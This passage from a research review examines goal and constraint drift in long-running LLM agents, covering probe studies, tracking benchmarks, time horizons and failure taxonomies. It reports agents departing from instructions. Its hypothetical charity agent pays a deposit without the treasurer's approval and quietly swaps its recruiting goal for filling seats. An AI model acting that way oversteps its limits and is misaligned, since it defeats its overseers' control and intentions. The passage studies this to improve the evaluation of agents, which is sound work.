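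To look for drift, Bai and colleagues divided each run into quarters and sampled up to eight operations from each, such as editing a file or running a command. An AI reviewer judged whether each operation still served the task and whether it followed the agent's original plan. Over full runs, 100% of the operations that could be judged served the task for GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. On the largest tasks, where drift should be easiest to find, the results for three of these models were:

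| Model | Serves the task, first quarter | Second | Third | Last | Follows the plan, first quarter | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.5% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 96.2% | 100% | 98.6% |

Kimi K3 did worst at the beginning, which is the opposite of what drift would produce. Most of its deviations broke an instruction about how to work, such as by writing code when it should only have been planning. Excluding these deviations raises its overall figure to 99.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its plan more often late in its runs, but nearly all of that work still served the goal, typically because someone had approved an addition after the agent wrote the plan. A measure that counted every departure from the plan as drift would have penalised the agent for working on approved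 additions.

The reviewers saw only about 8% of the operations, all from finished builds, so they could have missed a brief lapse, though probably not a steady decline over hours of work. When a second AI reviewer judged a sample again, the two agreed in 92.3% of cases, but nearly every label was positive, so they would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for this, agreement was a modest 0.443 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

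The agents also had a lot of help from a written plan, the progress ledger they kept, and the half-built game on disk. Nobody sent them emails urging them to make something else. The results show that length and compaction don't by themselves cause goal drift in current models with a good harness. They are compatible with agents drifting under pressure or after a change of goals.

The measure would also miss the charity's problem. Inviting a long-standing member helps fill the workshop, so a reviewer who saw only that invitation would probably approve it. The reviewer would need the full guest list to see that the agent has replaced the goal of bringing in new volunteers with that of filling seats. Bai and colleagues' agents could likewise stay on task and still produce a poor game. Players rarely preferred Kimi K3's games, which the researchers attribute mainly to how it tested its work.

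### Reading a goal from a model's activations

If goal drift came from a failure to bind or update, researchers might be able to detect the change inside the model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a first step in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, training probes on gpt-oss-20b as it moved through grids towards a goal square. The model's input included the whole grid at every step.

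Before the model began to reason, a small neural network could identify the type of each square from the model's activations with about 75% accuracy. A linear probe managed only 39% on 11 by 11 grids. The network placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, accuracy across the whole map fell to 60%, while accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans were much harder to read, and a probe identified the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

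Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the map they had decoded. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. Some of this must be coincidence, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards a given square. Still, the result suggests that an agent that doesn't seem to be pursuing its goal may be pursuing it with a faulty map. For the charity, that would be an agent that tries to recruit new volunteers but uses a list that wrongly marks old members as new.

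Other mistakes look more like distraction. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. An association from training may therefore compete with the goal in the prompt, even when the goal square is visible.

These experiments do not show how goals drift, because the goal in the grids never changed and the agent had no long history to remember. Replacing activations at a single layer also did not reliably change the agent's moves, and replacing them at every layer had an effect only at the grid or just before the answer. The probes can therefore read information without identifying the part of the model that uses it. The term *agents* is also broad here, since choosing a direction on a visible grid has little in common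 with managing a fund for 16 years.

No study appears to have traced goal drift to a circuit for binding or updating. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) presents an agent designed to distinguish drift in commitments from drift in bindings, which is a different task from finding such a circuit.

The stock-trading simulation would be a good place to look for the cause, because Qwen3-235B, an open model, sometimes names the correct phase there but keeps the wrong stocks. Researchers could copy activations from a run in which the model sells those stocks into one in which it keeps them. If correcting the representation of the current phase made the model sell, an updating failure would be a plausible cause, even though the model had named the phase correctly. If the model kept the stocks until researchers changed activations much closer to the trading decision, the fault would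 lie in how it turns a goal into action.

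## Whether tracking ability predicts agent performance

A short tracking test would help a developer choose a model for the charity's agent if it predicted which models go wrong on long tasks, even if it didn't show which circuit fails when a goal drifts. But an agent can complete its task and still break a rule, for example by paying the deposit without approval and then filling the hall with new volunteers. Another agent might follow the rule but lose the hall while it waits for the treasurer. A test could therefore predict task success without predicting constraint drift or goal drift. Success and rule-breaking could even rise together, because an agent that can't reach the payment page can't pay without approval.

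Stronger models do better at nearly everything, so a correlation between tracking scores and agent success could reflect general ability. To count as evidence about tracking in particular, tracking scores must predict success better than scores on a simpler task do, or improve a prediction that already uses the simpler task's scores.

### Tracking, arithmetic and tool use

Hou and colleagues made this comparison with the 18 models they had tested on gains, losses and transfers. They took each model's published scores from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) as of December 2025. BFCL tests whether models call software tools correctly, sometimes over several turns in which the situation changes. Hou and colleagues then checked how closely results on three of their own tests matched those scores. The tracking test was their main set of 60 questions, which left models almost no room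 to write out steps. The arithmetic test asked about a single update. The cancellation test listed updates that undo each other, so the right answer was always the starting number.

Their measure, Kendall's τ, looks at every pair of models and asks whether two tests put them in the same order. Leaving aside ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eighteen models make 153 pairs. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.449 would mean that the two rankings put about 72% of the pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.716 would mean about 86%. The table gives the correlations with 95% intervals.

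| Test | BFCL overall | BFCL multi-turn | BFCL agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0.449 (0.042 to 0.836) | 0.417 (0.015 to 0.792) | 0.449 (0.066 to 0.801) |
| Single-step arithmetic | 0.716 (0.532 to 0.856) | 0.740 (0.566 to 0.872) | 0.687 (0.482 to 0.845) |
| Cancellation | 0.270 (−0.135 to 0.683) | 0.290 (−0.119 to 0.700) | 0.296 (−0.133 to 0.718) |
| Tracking minus arithmetic | −0.267 (−0.661 to 0.094) | −0.323 (−0.696 to 0.024) | −0.238 (−0.631 to 0.112) |

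Models that track entities well tend to use tools well, but arithmetic has a higher correlation with tool use in every column. The intervals for the differences include zero, so the data don't establish that arithmetic is the better predictor, nor do they support the idea that tracking is. Among BFCL's 15 narrower categories, arithmetic was clearly the better predictor in three and tracking in none.

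Part of arithmetic's lead over tracking comes from the answer format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 got low tracking scores because the software cut off their replies. Excluding Anthropic's models changes the overall difference from −0.267 to 0.011. Excluding the four models that had most of their replies cut off changes it to 0.096 in favour of tracking, though the interval still includes zero.

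When models were allowed to write out their steps, as agents normally can, the tracking test's correlation with the overall BFCL score rose to 0.633, and with the agentic score to 0.719. However, 12 of the 18 models then got every question right, and the other six all have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The correlations therefore mostly reflect the difference between small models and the rest, which a developer could identify without a tracking test. A further set of questions about permissions, inventories and counts had correlations of 0.669 to 0.708 with the BFCL scores, about the same as arithmetic.

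All of this concerns success at using tools. BFCL does not measure whether a model keeps to a rule or a goal over hours of work, so even a much stronger correlation would not show whether tracking ability predicts drift.

### Giving an agent the correct state

Correlations can't show whether an agent would do better if it tracked better. Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, tested this more directly by having software supply agents with a perfect account of the situation. Their agents played three games:

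- In ListWorld, the agent deletes items from a list until it matches a target list. It must work from left to right and can't undo a deletion.
- In TreeWorld, it searches a branching tree for a particular value and can open only one node at a time.
- In GridWorld, it crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding holes.

ListWorld is a small tracking problem. Suppose the list is A, B, C, D, E, numbered from 0 to 4, and the agent has to delete B and D. Deleting item 1 removes B and moves D from position 3 to position 2. An agent that still uses the old numbering will delete item 3, which is now E, and lose the game.

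At each step, the software could add the current state, the next step of an optimal plan, or both. When it supplied the state, it could also delete the earlier history, because the agent no longer needed it. Rakhsha and colleagues tested these combinations on four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

State information helped most in TreeWorld, probably because the agent otherwise has to remember which branches it hasn't explored and go back to them. It made little difference in GridWorld, where the plan was more useful and removing the history hurt performance. In ListWorld, the largest gain came from removing the history. The correct list apparently helped less while the record of earlier deletions remained. Similarly, Qwen2.5-14B made better decisions from a list of current permissions when it didn't also have the access log.

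The value of each kind of help also changed with model size. Rakhsha and colleagues gave the larger models harder versions of the games so that all sizes started from about the same success rate. The larger models then gained more from state information. Deleting the history helped the two smaller models and hurt the two larger ones.

These experiments are good evidence that a better account of the situation can make an agent more successful. The effect varied with both the game and the model, so no single number could express how much tracking matters. Better tracking may not explain all of the benefit, because the added message also put the relevant facts at the end of the context, and the model no longer had to find them. The experiments measured success but did not test drift, since the agents had no competing goals and no rules beyond those of the game.

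### Small errors over many steps

Rakhsha and colleagues also found that agents could choose a good action more than 60% of the time and still almost never finish a long game. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, one mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent, its chance of completing n steps is

pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is 37%. With p = 0.999, it is 90%. To finish a task of 1,000 steps half the time, the agent would need a 99.93% chance of getting each step right.

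This makes it hard to predict performance on long tasks from short tests. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 55% chance of answering 60 questions without an error, so a perfect score barely distinguishes it from one that is right 99.9% of the time. Yet the second model would complete 100 steps without an error more than twice as often. The written-steps version of the tracking test has this problem, since 12 models tied at 60 out of 60.

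Mistakes of any kind, whether in arithmetic, planning or typing, compound according to the same formula, so a steep fall in success on longer tasks is not a sign of poor tracking.

Real errors also break both of the formula's assumptions. Errors are not independent if earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, as happened when models kept a running total, and this lowers the chance of success. Error rates can also differ between tasks, which can raise the chance of success. For example, if a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 98% of the steps right on the other half, its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 57% of the 100-step tasks instead of 37%.

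The assumption that errors can't be undone matters even more. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, and checks catch nine out of ten mistakes in time for it to repair them, only 0.1% of the steps end in lasting errors. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, although its unaided accuracy hasn't changed.

### Long tasks with and without notes

Agents do complete long tasks. The evaluation organisation METR measures this with a time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It reported a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since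 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Horizons are much shorter when a model has to answer without writing anything down. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that these horizons have doubled only about once a year, and that GPT-5.5's was about three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra also scored 100% on following chains of up to ten lookups in a single step, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. The horizon estimate is rough because Astra did so well on the existing tests that the researchers had to add ten imaginary longer ones, which they assumed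 it would fail. Without the imaginary tests, the calculation gave two and a half hours.

The two kinds of horizon come from different tasks, so the ratio between them has no precise meaning. Still, o3 had a horizon of nearly two hours as an agent, while the newer GPT-5.5 had one of about three minutes without written steps, so written steps and the agent's environment must help a great deal. Written steps let an agent save intermediate results. A programming agent that has lost track of its changes can open the file, which shows only the current version. Running its tests can also reveal an error it made an hour ago while there is still time to fix it.

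An agent with weak unaided tracking can therefore still finish long tasks. It still needs a correct account of the current state, but it can get help from sources such as files. Its unaided score should matter more when its surroundings don't record that state. The charity's agent can look up the hall's calendar and the bank balance, but the promise to the caterer and the director's change of date may exist only in the conversation, and no test will fail if the agent overlooks them.

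Agents also do better on software tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on tasks that require judgement, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. METR notes that agents' performance drops substantially when people assess the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on work inside AI companies, and finds that at an 80% success rate the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

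A 50% horizon also means that the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length. Since it measures task completion, it can't show how often the agent departed from an instruction along the way.

### How often failures are due to tracking

Another approach is to read the records of failed runs and count the causes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, did this for HORIZON, a benchmark that covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. A language model assigned causes to 1,995 failed runs by two models. Operating-system tasks account for 1,282 of them and have the most varied results:

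| Category | Meaning | Share of operating-system failures |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order | 36.7% |
| Instruction | The instruction is unclear, or the agent understands only part of it | 25.9% |
| Environment | Something changes or fails, often without the agent noticing | 17.3% |
| Memory limitation | The agent can no longer access the information | 15.1% |
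| History error accumulation | The agent builds on an earlier mistake | 0.1% |
| Catastrophic forgetting and false assumption | The agent stops applying an earlier rule, or relies on something it never checked | about 5% together |

None of these categories is state tracking. An agent that misses a change in its surroundings or builds on an earlier mistake has a wrong account of the situation. A tracking failure can also look like bad planning. In one of the robot examples, the plan has an arm grasp a second cube while it is still holding the first. The model might have planned badly, or it might have lost track of what was in the gripper. Planning errors make up 94.9% of the failures in the robot tasks, which isn't surprising, because the model had to write the whole plan before the robot moved.

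The categories also overlap. In an example of history error accumulation, an agent finds the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, then opens the page for video games without reporting the total. In another example, which Wang and colleagues describe as a loss of working memory, an agent finds the same total, opens the same page and then looks for the total again. It is also hard to choose one cause when a run contains several errors, and the 148 annotated agent runs in *TRAIL* (2025) contain an average of 5.68 errors each.

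Two experts who independently labelled 40 of HORIZON's failures reached an agreement of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's agreement with one human annotator was higher, at 0.84. This is good evidence that the model can reproduce one person's reading of a run, but a second person might read the same run differently. Forty runs are also too few to test the rarer categories, which matter most here.

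Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and catastrophic forgetting are the dominant bottlenecks, but their results support only the claim about planning errors. If each failure has one label, the shares they report for the other categories leave at most about 6% for catastrophic forgetting. They also attribute 27.5% of all failures to limits in the agent's design, meaning memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and false assumption. That is almost exactly the sum of the figures for the two models, 20.8% and 6.6%, whose average weighted by the number of failures is about 15%. It is also unclear which models they tested, since the main text names GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet and some captions name GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

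A classification by skills may be more useful for this question. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks. They divide failures into three types (planning and acting, monitoring, and judging the outcome) and link each type to the skills that the agent lacked. They label state tracking and adherence to policy as separate skills, so researchers could check whether the models that lose track of the state are also the ones that break policies. But the labels would need to be more reliable than HORIZON's.

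### Separating binding from commitment

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* reports apparently direct evidence that drift can occur without loss of tracking. Its agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. One component, the commitment store, holds a plan, and ordinary code keeps showing that plan to the part of the agent that acts. Another component repeats each goal next to the objects it concerns, to prevent the agent from confusing them. The experiment switches off each component in turn. A binding error means the agent takes the planned action on the wrong object, and abandonment means it follows neither the planned action nor the planned target.

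| Components switched on | Binding errors | Abandonment | Runs that formed a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Commitment store only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Binding component only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 of 3 |
| Neither | – | – | 0 of 4 |

Without the commitment store, the abandonment rate rises from 0% to 100%, while binding errors stay at zero. The paper presents this as a causal dissociation between these two kinds of drift.

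The zeros for binding are weak evidence, however, because code determines which object an action affects and catches actions that land on the wrong one. The model therefore has almost no opportunity to make a binding error, with or without the component meant to prevent such errors. The paper acknowledges that its design absorbs them. But if binding can hardly fail in any condition, the experiment can't show that it stays intact when commitment fails.

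The abandonment score has a different problem. An agent without a commitment store has no plan to abandon, so the software works out the plan that the full system would have followed and compares the agent's actions with it, without showing the agent the plan. An agent that departed from this plan might still have been working towards the right goal. The experiment shows that agents don't follow a plan that nobody gives them, which is a much weaker finding than goal abandonment.

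The evidence is also thin. The main comparison uses one game and three runs per condition, and only two of the three runs without the store produced an abandonment score. The only test in a second game was removing the binding component. No agent completed a level in 52 runs, as the paper acknowledges, so we can't tell whether following the plan would have helped. A better experiment would let the model choose the objects, show every agent the same plan at the start, and vary only whether the software keeps repeating it.

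### Tracking and drift in the same models

No published study appears to have measured tracking ability and drift in the same set of models and tested whether one predicts the other. The study of interactive stories based on films comes close, because it recorded conflicts with facts and with commitments in the same games. But each game ended at the first conflict, so the results can't show whether a narrator that got a fact wrong would have gone on to break a commitment.

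Combining results from separate studies doesn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both Hou and colleagues' tests and the stock-trading experiments. In the tests, it tracked either 0 or 60 out of 60 cases correctly, depending on how much it could write. In the trading simulation, when its goal was reversed, it kept pursuing the old goal if it couldn't reason first and usually adopted the new one if it could. The same model could therefore be evidence for or against a link between tracking ability and agent performance, depending on which conditions are compared. Both measurements have to allow the same amount of writing and the same tools.

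Comparing models would also require a large sample. With 18 models, the interval for the difference between tracking and arithmetic was about 0.75 wide. Such intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving the width would take around 72 models, and more in practice because models from the same company resemble one another.

Studying many runs of a few models would cost less. Researchers could copy the agent's history, as in StateTrack-Bench, just before each decision that a rule governs, but ask the copy for the relevant facts instead of the rule. In the charity's case, they would ask the copy who the treasurer is and whether that person has approved the payment, then check whether the original agent makes the payment. They could also ask a copy for the current goal before each round of invitations. If the copies were wrong no more often before breaches than before proper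 decisions, poor tracking could not explain the breaches, however well tracking ability predicted success at the task.
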